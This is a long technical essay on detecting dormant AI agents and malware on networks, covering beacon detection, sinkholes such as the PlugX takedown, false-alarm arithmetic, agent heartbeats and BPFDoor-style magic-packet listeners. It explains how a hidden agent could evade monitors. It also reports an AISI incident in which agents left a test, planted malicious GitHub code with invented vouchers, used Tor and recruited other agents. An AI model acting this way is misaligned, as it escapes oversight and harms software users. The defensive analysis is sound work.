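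Outside government, retention is often shorter. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, from Australia's cyber security centre and agencies in eight other countries, warns that default retention periods are often insufficient and that many systems overwrite old logs when storage runs out. Organisations can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, and some malware stays on a network for 70 to 200 days before it does obvious harm. An agent that checks in weekly would do so only 10 to 28 times in that period. A dormant agent might do no harm for much longer, so nothing would prompt anyone to save the logs.

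### Keeping smaller records for longer

A search for slow check-ins uses very little of the data in a log, so a defender short of storage can keep summaries instead of raw logs. *Reframing Threat Detection* (2019) describes esINSIDER, a system that reduces each day's records to activity statistics for every device, then combines the daily statistics over a longer window. For one customer, a day's statistics took up 7 GB, or 1% of the raw logs. At that ratio, the storage for one month of raw logs could hold eight years of summaries.

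Daily summaries can reveal activity that is too slight to notice on any one day but adds up over weeks. They add a delay of about 24 hours, which matters little in a search for intrusions that last for months. They also omit exact times, so an analyst can see that a laptop contacted an address every Monday for half a year, but not whether it did so at the same minute each time.

What to summarise matters more for a dormant agent, because its few kilobytes a week would be hard to notice in a device's total traffic. The summary has to keep each destination separate, as the source-destination pair does.

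Such a summary can still be small. A program could store one bit per hour for each pair, recording whether the two were in contact. A year would then take 8,760 bits, or about 1.1 kB, per pair, and 700,000 pairs would take less than 800 MB. The summary would preserve daily and weekly rhythms but not hourly ones. The number of pairs would grow over the year as people visited new sites. Deleting popular destinations would limit that growth but create the same blind spot as in MORTON.

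Analysing long records also requires logs from DHCP, the service that assigns network addresses, because they show which machine had which address. Without them, one laptop's 26 weekly check-ins may look like 26 separate sources. ASD's ACSC ranks DHCP logs 15th of 16 in its priorities for office networks, with web proxies 12th and DNS 13th. It bases the order on how likely attackers are to target a system and how much damage would follow. That is reasonable for most intrusions, but an organisation that saved space by cutting from the bottom of the list would lose much of what it needs to find an agent that checks in rarely.

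### Pooling machines and networks

If several machines have copies of the same agent, a defender can pool their check-ins. Ten copies that each poll weekly leave about 43 log lines in a month, instead of the four or so from a single copy.

*Global Analysis with Aggregation-based Beaconing Detection across Large Campus Networks*, which Yizhe Zhang and colleagues presented at the ACSAC security conference in 2023, tested pooling on ten months of traffic from two large university campuses, more than 75 billion connections. Pairs are difficult to score on university networks because several things can break up a pair's series. Visitors' devices come and go, many machines share one public address, some parts of the network have no sensors, and overloaded logging equipment drops records.

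The researchers therefore ignored which machine made each connection and built one time series per server name, combining traffic from all the machines, several network protocols and both campuses. If several machines contact a server with the same period, their combined traffic also has that period, but with more noise than a clean series from one machine.

To deal with the noise, the program first applies empirical mode decomposition, which splits a series into simpler oscillations, from the fastest to the slowest. The program keeps only the fastest. It then looks for a period much as BAYWATCH does, using shuffled copies, frequency analysis and autocorrelation. Keeping only the fastest oscillation probably suits frequent beacons better than slow ones, because a daily rhythm may end up in one of the discarded parts if a site also has quicker traffic.

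On one month of campus traffic, the program found 13,837 periodic server names and BAYWATCH found 10,841. Two other detectors found none. Nobody knew the correct number, so the extra 28% could include mistakes as well as beacons that BAYWATCH missed.

To test the effect of pooling alone, Zhang and colleagues compared data from one campus with data from both, using the same number of server names in each set. In the combined set, names visited on both campuses had traffic from both. On an average day, the researchers detected 43% more periodic names in the combined set than with a single network.

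The campuses contacted more than 500,000 names a day, of which over 15,000 were periodic. Most of the periodic names were harmless, so the system needed a second stage to rank them. The researchers trained a model on verdicts from VirusTotal, using each name's periodicity, its history and its connections to other names and machines. The model added some of its own confident verdicts to its training data and later learned from analysts' decisions. It sent analysts about ten cases a day. Over the whole study it identified 1,387 malicious names, 781 of which VirusTotal had not yet flagged.

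These results support pooling, but they don't show how well it works for check-ins a day apart. The 43% covers periodic names of every kind, including software updates. Pooling adds nothing if only one machine in all the networks has the agent.

#### Five hundred daily visitors

Even many copies may not produce a strong rhythm. Suppose 500 copies each check the same little-visited address once a day, at fixed times spread randomly around the clock. They make 15,000 connections in 30 days, about one every three minutes, so the address looks busy, but the gaps between connections look random.

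The clock hand from the periodogram shows what happens to the daily rhythm. If the hand turns once a day, each copy contributes 30 arrows that point the same way. But the 500 copies point in 500 different directions, and most of the arrows cancel out. The distance from the start of the chain to its end depends on how the copies are timed:

| Timing of the 500 copies | Typical distance after 30 days |
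|---|---|
| All at the same moment each day | 15,000 |
| Each at its own fixed time | about 670 |
| Each at a new random time every day | about 120 |

One copy reaches 30. If each copy checks in at a fixed time, 500 copies produce 500 times as much traffic as one copy, but a rhythm only about 22 times as strong. The pattern still repeats every 24 hours, so a long record with exact times could reveal it. If the copies check in at a new time each day, the result is the same as for 15,000 random visits.

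The number of machines contacting a domain is often the better clue. Oprea and colleagues counted how many machines contacted each rare domain and how many did so automatically. Most harmless rare domains had only one visitor, so a rare domain was more suspicious when several machines contacted it automatically. RITA, by contrast, treats an address as more suspicious when few machines contact it. The two rules are compatible, because a domain contacted by five of a company's 100,000 machines is still rare.

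#### A day is also a human rhythm

A one-day period is hard to attribute to a timer because people also have daily habits. Someone who opens the same news site every morning visits it about every 24 hours. A laptop that checks for updates when its owner turns it on produces the same pattern, as would a watcher that started with the computer. With 30 days of logs, a periodogram can't separate a 24-hour period from one of 24 hours and 10 minutes, so a timer and a daily habit appear at the same frequency.

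Weekends and public holidays can help separate automated check-ins from employees' daily visits, if the machine stays on. A check-in that arrives on Christmas morning at the usual minute is unlikely to come from an employee. Changes to and from summer time can also help. People still start work at the same local time, so their visits shift by an hour in logs that use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which ASD's ACSC recommends. A timer that counts 24 hours doesn't shift, though a task scheduled in local time does. Where clocks change, a year of logs usually includes two of these changes, while 30 days usually include none.

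### Meeting the copies where they call

Every copy that polls has to contact the place where its trigger will appear. A defender who controls that place doesn't need to find a regular interval between check-ins, because a single check-in reveals the machine. If 500 copies poll weekly, about 71 check in each day, and after a week every copy that is running and online has checked in once.

A sinkhole has to be at the exact address the malware contacts, because the internet delivers a connection only to whoever holds that address. A defender can take over the address of an attacker's own server by registering its domain name if it has been abandoned, persuading a registrar or hosting company to transfer it, or obtaining a court order. Defenders can't take over a blockchain entry in these ways.

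*Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) describes a sinkhole for Conficker, a worm that tried different control domains every day, which made it harder to shut down. Volunteers registered some of the domains before the attackers could use them and logged every connection. The domains had no content for people, so the volunteers could treat the visitors as infected machines. They could not assume the same about visitors to a busy public page, even if its owner shared the logs.

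#### PlugX after its operators left

PlugX is a remote-control program that several Chinese espionage groups have used for more than 15 years. One group, Mustang Panda, had a version that copied itself onto USB drives and from there to other Windows computers. Every copy contacted a server at the same IP address, which was written into the program. This version spread around the world and kept spreading after its operators stopped using that server.

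In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) describe taking over that address for the French security company Sekoia in September 2023. The address had gone quiet, and acquiring it cost $7. Their server was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second, and it checked each one for header fields that PlugX uses, to exclude other visitors.

Over six months, 2.5 million different addresses from more than 170 countries contacted the server, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. TechRadar's *Millions of devices still connect to this dangerous malware* reports the 2.5 million as connections, but at 1,000 requests a second the server would have passed that number within an hour. The number of addresses also differs from the number of computers, because one address can serve a whole office and a home computer may have many addresses in six months. These changing home addresses probably explain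 much of the difference between the daily figure and the total.

At the initial rate, each address would have sent roughly 900 requests a day. PlugX was polling far more often than a dormant agent needs to, so the case isn't a test of slow polling. Its traffic should have been easy to find locally, yet the owners of infected computers were typically unaware of it, according to the Justice Department. The case is good evidence that abandoned programs can poll for years unnoticed, and that a sinkhole can find them cheaply.

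The sinkhole could also send commands. PlugX encrypted its messages, but part of the key was in every copy, the server supplied the rest, and PlugX did not check the server's identity. Aimé and Meslay found that a single reply, the same for every machine, would make PlugX delete itself but leave any infected USB drive untouched. A more thorough method took six replies and could also clean a drive that was plugged in at the time, but it required rearranging the owner's files.

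Anyone else who obtained the address could also have sent orders, so defenders have good reason to claim abandoned addresses. A program that accepted only signed commands would still reveal itself by contacting a sinkhole, but it would ignore a defender's order to delete itself. Defenders would also have to know what reply a dormant agent expects, because an empty server could activate an agent that wakes when a message stops appearing.

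#### The removal from American computers

Deleting software from other people's computers requires legal authority. In the United States, the FBI obtained it through a series of 14-day warrants, the first on 28 August 2024. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the ninth warrant explains the procedure. French police had gained access to the server. When an infected machine checked in, the server requested its address and, if the machine was in the United States, sent the command to delete PlugX. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files.

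The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. Later that month the Justice Department announced that the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. According to the FBI, at least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. That figure covers a longer period and counts a machine again whenever its address changes, so the two can't be used to calculate a success rate. The clean-up was incomplete. In December 2024 the FBI still believed that many American computers were infected, and the number it cleaned each day had not fallen.

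The server could reach a machine only when the machine contacted it. This was not a major obstacle with PlugX, but a watcher that polled once a month would have had about an even chance of checking in during any one 14-day warrant, and would have checked in about four times over the full 18 weeks. An operation against slow pollers has to last longer than their polling interval.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the sinkhole's logs and ten carried out removals, sending 59,475 deletion payloads to 5,539 addresses, or nearly 11 per address. This could be because several infected computers shared an address or because USB drives reinfected the same computers.

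Some copies of the PlugX worm never reached the server. Sekoia pointed out, in a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *PlugX Malware* (2024), that the worm can live on networks with no internet connection and on long-unused USB drives. Beacon detection would miss a stored copy of an AI agent for the same reason.

PlugX also had no active operator to move it elsewhere, unlike Dridex, a program that criminals used to steal banking details. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) found that Dridex's use of servers grew and became more varied during a 60-day sinkhole operation in late 2015, instead of shrinking as expected. The operators may have switched to backup servers that the authorities weren't tracking, or the sinkhole may not have worked properly. The FBI similarly worried that hackers would change PlugX, so it asked the court to keep its warrants secret. A dormant agent with only one address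 in its watcher would be easier to cut off, but working copies of the agent might be able to update it.

### Probing for the server

Defenders can take over a control server's address only once they know it. *BotScan* (Alam, Jain and colleagues, 2026) searches for these servers by contacting large numbers of addresses and pretending to be an infected machine. The method doesn't depend on how often real infected machines check in, because the server has to be ready to answer them at any time.

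BotScan starts with samples of malware for internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers. It runs each sample in isolation for three hours, records what the sample sends to its control server, and works out whether that message can be sent again. BotScan can repeat some messages exactly, but in others it has to fill in details such as the infected device's address. Of 1,842 samples, it could imitate at least 72% and could not imitate 3%. The remaining 25% were inconclusive because they didn't run or got no answer from a server.

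Deciding where to look is harder. The researchers chose 2.5 million addresses, each with about 65,000 ports (the numbered entry points at which a program can listen), for a total of 163.9 billion combinations. Control servers tend to cluster in the same parts of the address space, so BotScan starts near known ones and then searches more in areas where it gets answers. Starting from 11 known servers, it found 33 new ones after trying one million combinations, or 0.0006% of the total. The best alternative found about half as many.

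In two longer searches, Alam and colleagues found 896 live servers, 112 of which were missing from three widely used threat lists. The servers answered about one probe in ten over 20 days, so a single scan would miss most of them. If each probe had an independent 10% chance of an answer, it would take 22 probes to find a server with 90% probability.

Unlike a sinkhole, BotScan doesn't require control of any address, but it finds only the servers, not the machines that call them. It also requires a sample of the malware, and nobody has a sample of a dormant agent's watcher. Even with a sample, probing would reveal little if the watcher requested an ordinary web page, because a normal server sends the same page to anyone who requests it.

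When probing finds a server, defenders can search old logs for its address. One matching line in a year of flow records is enough to identify a machine to inspect, even if the watcher on it checked in only once a month.

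## Telling a hostile check-in from ordinary automatic traffic

Most programs that connect on a timer are harmless. Mail programs check for new messages, computers correct their clocks, and games report that a player is still online. A regular connection therefore justifies a closer look, but a defender needs other evidence to conclude that it comes from malware or a dormant AI agent.

### What polls on a real network

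Haffey, Arlitt and Williamson, in *Modeling, Analysis, and Characterization of Periodic Traffic on a Campus Edge Network*, measured how much periodic traffic a large network carries. For seven weeks in early 2017, they logged all 15.2 billion connections between the University of Calgary, which had about 35,000 students and staff, and the rest of the internet.

They grouped the connections by pair of machines, protocol and server port. A group counted as periodic if it had at least four connections and the gaps between them had a variance below 0.5. If the gaps are measured in seconds, the standard deviation must be below about 0.7 seconds whether the program connects every minute or every day, which is very strict for slow timers. An hourly check-in with ±5% jitter has a standard deviation of about 104 seconds and would not count.

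The researchers found 244,569 instances of periodic traffic. These made up only 0.016% of all connections, but they averaged about 5,000 a day, far too many for a security team to investigate one by one.

Peer-to-peer programs, in which users' computers exchange data directly, produced 48% of the instances of periodic traffic. Much of the rest came from familiar products. Apple's notification service connected every 15 minutes, Skype and Google Hangouts every 9 minutes, and the game store Steam every 90 seconds to two minutes. Other programs checked for updates, uploaded logs or made backups. In 29% of instances there was no reply, often because a scanner was probing for machines or a program kept calling a computer that had gone offline. A working dormant agent calls out and gets a reply, which also happened in 62% of the instances.

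About 40% of the periods were a minute or less, 97% were under an hour, and fewer than 0.1% were longer than a day. A defender who has found a watcher that polls once a day therefore has few harmless timers to confuse it with.

Most periodic traffic also stopped within an hour (71% of instances), because people closed programs, moved around the campus or switched off their laptops. Only 232 instances continued for nearly all seven weeks, and the campus machine started the contact in 88 of these. A dormant agent with a precise timer, on a server that never shut down, would have been on that list of 88 instead of the list of 244,569. The list would have missed an agent on a laptop that slept every night, because each sleep would interrupt the series.

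The researchers' measurements exposed a botnet called Sality, which they first noticed because of its periodic connections. They then identified it by comparing its behaviour with published descriptions and looking up its addresses in a malware-tracking database. Nobody has such records for a dormant agent, so its periodic connections could be noticed but not identified this way.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

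Suppose a company has 2 million source-destination pairs a day that connect regularly enough for a detector to test, and one of them belongs to a dormant agent. A detector that catches every hostile pair and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones would still raise about 2,000 false alarms a day, along with one true alarm. At five minutes per alarm, an analyst would need about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour days, to check one day's alarms.

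The *base rate* is the share of cases that are hostile before any test, here one in 2 million. In this example, an alarm from a detector that is right about 99.9% of harmless pairs has a one in 2,001 chance, or 0.05%, of being correct. Expecting nearly all such alarms to be correct is the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of overlooking the base rate. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied the concept to intrusion detection in 2000.

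The detection rate is already 100%, so it can't be improved. For analysts to receive no more than ten cases a day, including the true one, the detector could flag at most about one in 222,000 harmless pairs.

Testing again the next day doesn't solve the problem either. If false alarms happened purely by chance, only about two of the 2 million harmless pairs would set off the detector on both days. But many of them come from programs that run on timers, which will be just as regular the next day. Analysts can add each program to a list of exceptions after identifying it, but on a network like Calgary's, where most periodic traffic lasts less than an hour, new cases would keep appearing.

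Other evidence has to do the rest. It is easiest to combine as odds, the number of hostile pairs for each harmless one:

odds after a clue = odds before × (share of hostile pairs with the clue / share of harmless pairs with it).

After the alarm, the odds that a flagged pair is hostile are 1 to 2,000. Suppose 90% of hostile pairs but only 5% of the harmless flagged ones involve a destination that hardly any other machine contacts. Checking for this improves the odds by a factor of 18, to about 1 to 111. Suppose also that 90% of hostile pairs and 2% of harmless ones involve an unfamiliar program. Checking for that improves the odds by a factor of 45, to about 1 to 2.5, which an analyst could easily handle. However, the hostile pair has to pass both tests, so there is a 19% chance of discarding it.

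These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two clues are independent. In practice, they often occur together for harmless reasons. For example, an employee might install an obscure hobby program that is unfamiliar and contacts a rare destination. The second clue should therefore count for less than it does in the formula.

### Narrowing the list

In Hu and colleagues' BAYWATCH, the search for a repeating period is only one of eight filters. They fall into four stages.

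The first stage removes familiar destinations, using one list of sites that are popular worldwide and another of sites that many of the company's own machines visit. The second stage is the period search. The third looks for other signs of malware among the periodic pairs that remain. It checks whether the web address contains words typical of harmless automatic requests, whether the same behaviour has come up before, and whether the letters in the site's name form an unlikely sequence, as they often do when malware generates its own names. After this stage ranks the cases, analysts investigate some of them in the last stage, and a classifier trained on their verdicts helps to sort the rest.

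BAYWATCH saves computation by using a quick lookup to remove most of the traffic before the slower period search begins. Traffic removed by mistake is never checked again, so BAYWATCH, like MORTON, misses triggers on popular sites.

The check for earlier cases has a similar weakness. It keeps analysts from seeing the same update program every week, but if someone once dismissed a dormant agent's check-ins as harmless, it would also hide those check-ins for as long as the agent stayed dormant.

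How useful each clue is depends mainly on where the agent looks for its trigger:

| Clue | The agent has its own server | The agent reads a popular site |
|---|---|---|
| Few machines contact the destination | Strong, because few other machines have a reason to call it | Misleading, because many other machines visit |
| The contact began recently | Useful in the first days or weeks | Weak, because the site is already familiar |
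| The contact continues for months, day and night | Useful on machines that are always on | Useful if the user's own visits don't obscure it |
| An unfamiliar program made the connection | Strong | Strong, and often the best clue available |

RITA can treat a long-established destination as less suspicious, which helps when searching for new infections. The Calgary figures suggest that a long-running contact is more suspicious when searching for a dormant agent on a server, because few outgoing timers there ran without a break for seven weeks. A defender could run two separate searches, one for new contacts and one for contacts that never stop.

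Network traffic usually doesn't reveal which program made a connection, but the start of an encrypted connection offers a hint. Programs propose encryption settings in slightly different ways, and tools such as Zeek can turn these differences into a fingerprint. In his test of AI agent traffic, Sohail used a client written in Python. Its fingerprint showed that it was not a browser but matched nothing in a database of malicious fingerprints. A watcher written with the same common library would have the same fingerprint, as would thousands of harmless scripts, so identifying the program requires software on the machine itself.

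### Ordinary agents that wake on a timer

Legitimate AI agents now check in on a schedule too. OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs a personal AI agent, often on the user's own computer. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the program wakes the model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some types of Anthropic login. At each of these wake-ups, called heartbeats, the model receives an instruction to read a file called HEARTBEAT.md, where the user can list recurring jobs, and to report anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the user normally never sees.

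Unless the user sets active hours, a dormant AI agent can check in 48 times a day, including at night. These check-ins are automatic, regular and unrelated to what the user is doing at the time, which is the kind of traffic that beacon detectors look for.

OpenClaw's heartbeats are not perfectly regular. It skips one when the heartbeat file exists but contains no real instructions, or when none of the listed tasks is due, and it postpones one when the agent is busy. An example in the documentation checks email every 30 minutes and the calendar every two hours. On the network, the email check would look much like a dormant agent polling a mailbox.

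Data volume can help to tell an agent's heartbeat from a watcher's check-in. Each heartbeat is a full turn of the agent, and if it includes the whole conversation so far, it can send the model about 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 400 kB, about 70 times the 5.7 kB in the earlier example of a watcher's check-in. But the difference is much smaller with an OpenClaw setting that starts a fresh session each time and sends 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, or about 8 to 20 kB. If the model runs on the same computer, the agent needs no outside connection to reach it.

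Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar function in another agent, Hermes, which a user can have check a software deployment every ten minutes. The instruction runs only once the interval has passed and the session is idle, so a long task delays the next heartbeat. The resulting gaps would look like jitter, although nobody has tried to hide the traffic.

#### Instructions from a web page

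In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, introduced the closest legitimate counterpart to a dormant agent's watcher. Willison quotes its installation instructions, which add a job to the agent's heartbeat file. If at least four hours have passed since the last visit, the agent is to fetch a page from Moltbook's website "and follow it".

An agent that checked in this way would request the same page up to six times a day and act on whatever it found there. The requests would come from a program the user had installed on purpose and go to a site that many other agents also visited.

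Willison pointed out that the site's owner, or anyone who broke into the site, could change the instructions. ClawHub, a registry of add-ons for OpenClaw, gives a similar warning about the Moltbook add-on. It adds that the agent stores an access key, which makes hostile instructions more dangerous.

If somebody replaced the page, the next check-in would look almost the same as earlier ones. None of the clues in the table would reveal the change, because the agent and its polling would still be legitimate and only the instructions would be hostile. A defender would have to inspect the page, limit what the agent may do after reading it, or stop agents from taking instructions from outside pages.

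### One minute of simulated agent traffic

In a September 2026 paper, Sohail asks whether security tools mistake working agents for malware, and concludes that they don't and that they miss agent traffic instead. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion for beacon detection.

Sohail wrote a program that generated eleven traffic patterns. Seven imitated agents using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to call remote tools. Two imitated malware, one a person browsing, and one routine automation. He ran each pattern five times, for 60 seconds each time, with encrypted, decrypted and unencrypted traffic. RITA gave all eleven a beacon score of 0.0.

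He attributes the zeros for the simulated malware to the shortage of connection records mentioned earlier, fewer than 12 per run. For the agents, he argues that the pauses while a model generates its output make the timing so lopsided and variable that RITA doesn't recognise it as a beacon.

The paper gives enough detail to check the second explanation. The main agent pattern draws its gaps from a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve, here with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The average gap is

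e^(1.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 5.1 seconds,

so a 60-second run contains only about 12 requests. That is right at the limit below which, by Sohail's own account, RITA could not score the malware. If several requests shared a connection, there would have been even fewer records.

The timing isn't especially lopsided either. The quartiles of this distribution are about 3.2, 4.5 and 6.3 seconds, which gives

Bowley skewness = (6.3 + 3.2 − 2 × 4.5) / (6.3 − 3.2) ≈ 0.17

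when calculated without rounding. Purely random contacts have a skewness of 0.26. The median absolute deviation is about a third of the median, which places the pattern between timers with ±50% and ±100% jitter. RITA should find such timing less regular than a plain timer, but hardly off the scale.

Another agent pattern sends requests at steady machine speed, so skewness cannot explain its score of zero. Timing is also only one of RITA's four sub-scores, so irregular timing alone would not normally reduce the total to exactly 0.0. The simplest explanation for all eleven zeros is that RITA had too little data, since it normally examines 24 hours of traffic and Sohail gave it one minute.

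The experiment therefore can't show whether RITA would flag ordinary agents over a full day. A fair test would record real agents, including their idle heartbeats, for at least a day, and would first confirm that RITA detects the simulated malware under the same conditions.

Sohail also ran the traffic through Suricata, a program that compares network content with known attack patterns. With 44,236 rules active, it raised no malware alerts, and its few matches came from a header the traffic generator omitted. This result is more reliable but less surprising, since the simulated requests contained no attack.

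One proposal is for agents to identify themselves with a standard label at the start of each encrypted connection. A defender could then recognize honest agents without decrypting anything, which would leave less harmless traffic to search for hostile check-ins. But a hostile program could omit the label or copy it, so the label would not prove that a connection was safe.

### Timing inside the machine

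Hostile activity can be easier to tell from ordinary activity inside a computer than in network traffic. In *Whetstones* (preliminary version, August 2026), Luo built an attack program that adapts to defences and a detector to catch it, then had them compete on isolated virtual machines. The attack program is a small trained policy rather than a language model. It has about 3.5 million parameters, some 2,000 times fewer than a 7-billion-parameter model.

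The detector mainly uses events on the machine itself, such as one program starting another. One measure is the coefficient of variation (CV) of the gaps between a program's events. The CV for "sleep" processes, which scripts use to wait, was 0.310 in the attack program and 9.786 in normal activity. With a limit of 1.5, the timing test flagged all 15 of the attacker's processes and one of 15 harmless ones.

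That limit would not work on network connections. Normal activity inside these machines came in bursts separated by long silences, so nearly everything harmless had a CV above 1.5. On a network, a limit of 1.5 would flag both a mail program's timer, which has a CV near 0, and purely random contacts, which have a CV of about 1.

The complete detector caught 93% of the attacker's events. After 20 minutes of calibration on a new machine, it wrongly flagged 3.84% of harmless events, but Luo's tables give a total false-alarm rate of about 25% when they count alarms from all the detector's parts. These rates are per event rather than per source-destination pair, but they show how far laboratory figures can be from what a large network needs. If the same rates applied to 2 million pairs, 3.84% would mean 76,800 false alarms a day and 25% would mean 500,000.

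Detection depended heavily on the timing test and fell to 73.9% without it. Used alone, the timing test caught 89.7% of the attacker's events and flagged 9.3% of harmless ones. A later variant of the attacker completed its tasks and was not caught in Luo's test rounds.

Luo also built a version for network traffic. It detected all 85 simulated attacks and wrongly flagged 0.10% of harmless traffic, the same rate that produces 2,000 false alarms in the base-rate example. When Luo trained it on artificial traffic, it flagged every real connection it checked. Training it on the device's own traffic fixed this.

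Normal behaviour also changes over time. On a public collection of recordings from Windows computers, the detector Luo trained flagged no harmless events from its training period, but flagged between 5% and 24% of them about a week later. Detection ranged from 23% to 87% and was lowest for attackers who worked slowly and behaved like ordinary users. A defender would have to retrain such a system regularly to keep up with changes in normal behaviour. If a dormant agent were already on the machine, retraining could teach the system to treat the agent's check-ins as normal.

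The method is of little use while an agent is waiting. Luo acknowledges that an attacker who acts about once an hour may escape notice, and the 7% of events that the detector missed came from periods when the attacker was only sleeping. The timing test needs at least 20 gaps between check-ins, which takes 20 hours if the agent checks in hourly.

### Identifying the program

A harmless program can behave exactly like a hostile one. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, call such pairs "behavioural twins" and use them to show what no behavioural detector can do. Let β(p) stand for everything a detector can observe about how program p behaves, including its timing and the number of its connections. If a is an agent, b is its harmless twin and a detector f uses only behaviour, then

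β(a) = β(b) implies f(a) = f(b).

A script that checks a shop's page every hour for a lower price can have the same timing and data sizes as a dormant agent's watcher. A detector that uses only these features must either flag both or miss both. No better formula for regularity will separate them, because they differ in which program is running, whom it contacts and what it does with the answer.

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector to find AI agents that employees run without their company's approval. It runs on each Windows computer, where it can identify which program opened a connection. It looks for a program that is connected to a known AI service and has also started a command shell, which lets it act on the machine. It also examines installed software, settings and files left behind by earlier use.

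Agent Detector was tested on one computer with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, each run five times. Three of the harmless workloads ran an agent's script but contacted a service unrelated to AI. Agent Detector found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. Two rules that used only behaviour flagged those three workloads and an ordinary software installation.

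The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Canale and Soulis had corrected the tool after earlier versions failed on some of the same cases, and two agents appeared in only three of their five runs. The failure of the behaviour-only rules is more reliable, since it follows from the twin argument regardless of the test's details.

The tool would rarely detect a dormant agent, because it scans the computer once an hour and detects only the connections open at that moment. In a separate test, 15 of 40 scans at random times (38%) detected an agent that connected intermittently. The hourly watcher in the earlier example was connected for about 0.3 seconds an hour, so a scan at a random moment would have a 1 in 12,000 chance of detecting it. With hourly scans, the first detection would take about 16 months on average.

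The tool would not recognise a check-in from a dormant agent waiting for a trigger. The agent contacts the place where the trigger will appear, which need not be an AI service, and it does not need to start a shell before then. The tool's search for installed software and settings is more promising, because those remain on the disk while an agent is dormant. On the test computer, this search found traces of several AI programs that were no longer installed. However, it can recognise only products in its catalogue, and it missed an agent running inside a virtual machine on the same computer.

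Software that records every connection as it happens, and the program that made it, avoids the problem of timing. It could distinguish an hourly watcher from the mail program that contacts the same provider. The record doesn't prove that an unfamiliar program is hostile, but it gives the defender a specific file to examine.

### An unusual route instead of a regular one

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI's security team noticed on 28 July 2026 that data was leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The alert exposed an AI agent acting without permission, and it did not depend on the traffic being regularly timed.

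The agent had been assigned a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with open internet access to download tools. It left the exercise and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, inventing people to vouch for the code. It used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

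AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent had left public messages on GitHub inviting other agents to cooperate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The agents that read the messages were already at work, as on the German wiki, so the messages did not wake a dormant copy.

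The activity began on 25 July, three days before the alert. Connections to GitHub were normal for an agent working on a computing task, but connections to Tor stood out. AISI acknowledges that general security monitoring detected the traffic after it had occurred, and that monitoring designed for the exercise could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

AISI is now adding to these exercises the detailed network controls that it says it already used in all its other evaluations. Such controls can change the base rate, because a machine that may contact only a short list of addresses sends hardly any harmless traffic elsewhere. A single check-in to an unlisted server is then enough for an alert, and the defender doesn't have to wait for a pattern. An agent could still look for a trigger on an allowed site, and many software tasks would need GitHub to be on the list.

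## Agents that send nothing until something wakes them

A polling agent has to call out sooner or later, so a short list of allowed addresses can expose it. A dormant agent with an *inert design* sends no network traffic while it waits, so a beacon detector has no intervals to measure. The agent starts when an external trigger or an event on its own machine wakes it.

The other signs a defender can look for depend on how much of the agent is running while it waits. A program that keeps a connection open still exchanges small packets with its server dozens or hundreds of times a day, while files in a forgotten cloud account do nothing.

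### A connection held open

A mail program can log in once, leave the connection open and let the server notify it when a message arrives, instead of asking for new messages every ten minutes. The IMAP mail protocol has had a command for this since 1997, and many chat programs work similarly. A dormant agent's watcher could wait for its trigger in the same way. This would require a small program running on the machine and an account or server at the other end.

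The connection is nearly silent. Home routers and office firewalls use address translation, which lets many machines share one public address. They keep a table of open connections so that they can pass each reply to the right machine, and they delete entries that have been quiet for too long. To prevent this, one end occasionally sends a keep-alive, an empty packet of about 50 bytes, and the other end acknowledges it. Mail servers also log out silent users, so under the IMAP standard, programs should renew the waiting command at least every 29 minutes.

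Whether a defender notices such a connection depends on how the network keeps its logs. Zeek normally writes a line when a connection ends, so a session that has been open for a month may not have one yet. Many routers instead close a flow record after a short silence, often 15 seconds, and start a new one when the next packet arrives. If the keep-alives come every five minutes, the log lists 288 short connections a day, evenly spaced and equal in size. A beacon detector would give them a high score even though the machine connected only once.

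After weeks of empty packets, the server sends one with a message in it at the moment of waking. Whatever the watcher starts next produces its own traffic.

Held-open connections break easily. The program has to reconnect whenever the laptop goes to sleep or changes networks, or the server restarts. If the server has disappeared, the program will probably retry on a timer, which is polling. A defender can also force reconnections at chosen times. A firewall that ends every session after eight hours makes the program reconnect three times a day.

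### A listener that waits for one packet

A program that accepts incoming connections usually opens a numbered port. Anyone can find an open port by scanning the machine from outside, and the machine's own tools list it too. A silent listener opens no port and instead uses the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which administrators normally use to record selected traffic. A short filter runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and compares each arriving packet with a pattern. Packets that don't match continue as usual. When a packet matches, the listener typically gives its sender remote control of the machine. Researchers call the matching packet a "magic packet".

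All the known examples are ordinary malware that waits for a human operator. The same packet could just as well start an AI agent.

#### BPFDoor

BPFDoor is a Linux program that a Chinese espionage group has used mainly against telephone companies. Rapid7's *BPFdoor in Telecom Networks* (2026) reports that it sends no check-ins, doesn't respond to scans and doesn't appear in the usual port listings. The consultancy PwC identified the group in 2021, according to *Earth Bluecrow Deploys BPFDoor Malware Across Telcos in Asia*, an advisory from Singapore's telecoms regulator, IMDA. The Stack's *BPFDoor* (2022) reported that the program had been in use for at least five years and was on thousands of Linux systems, and that makers of security software had almost completely missed it.

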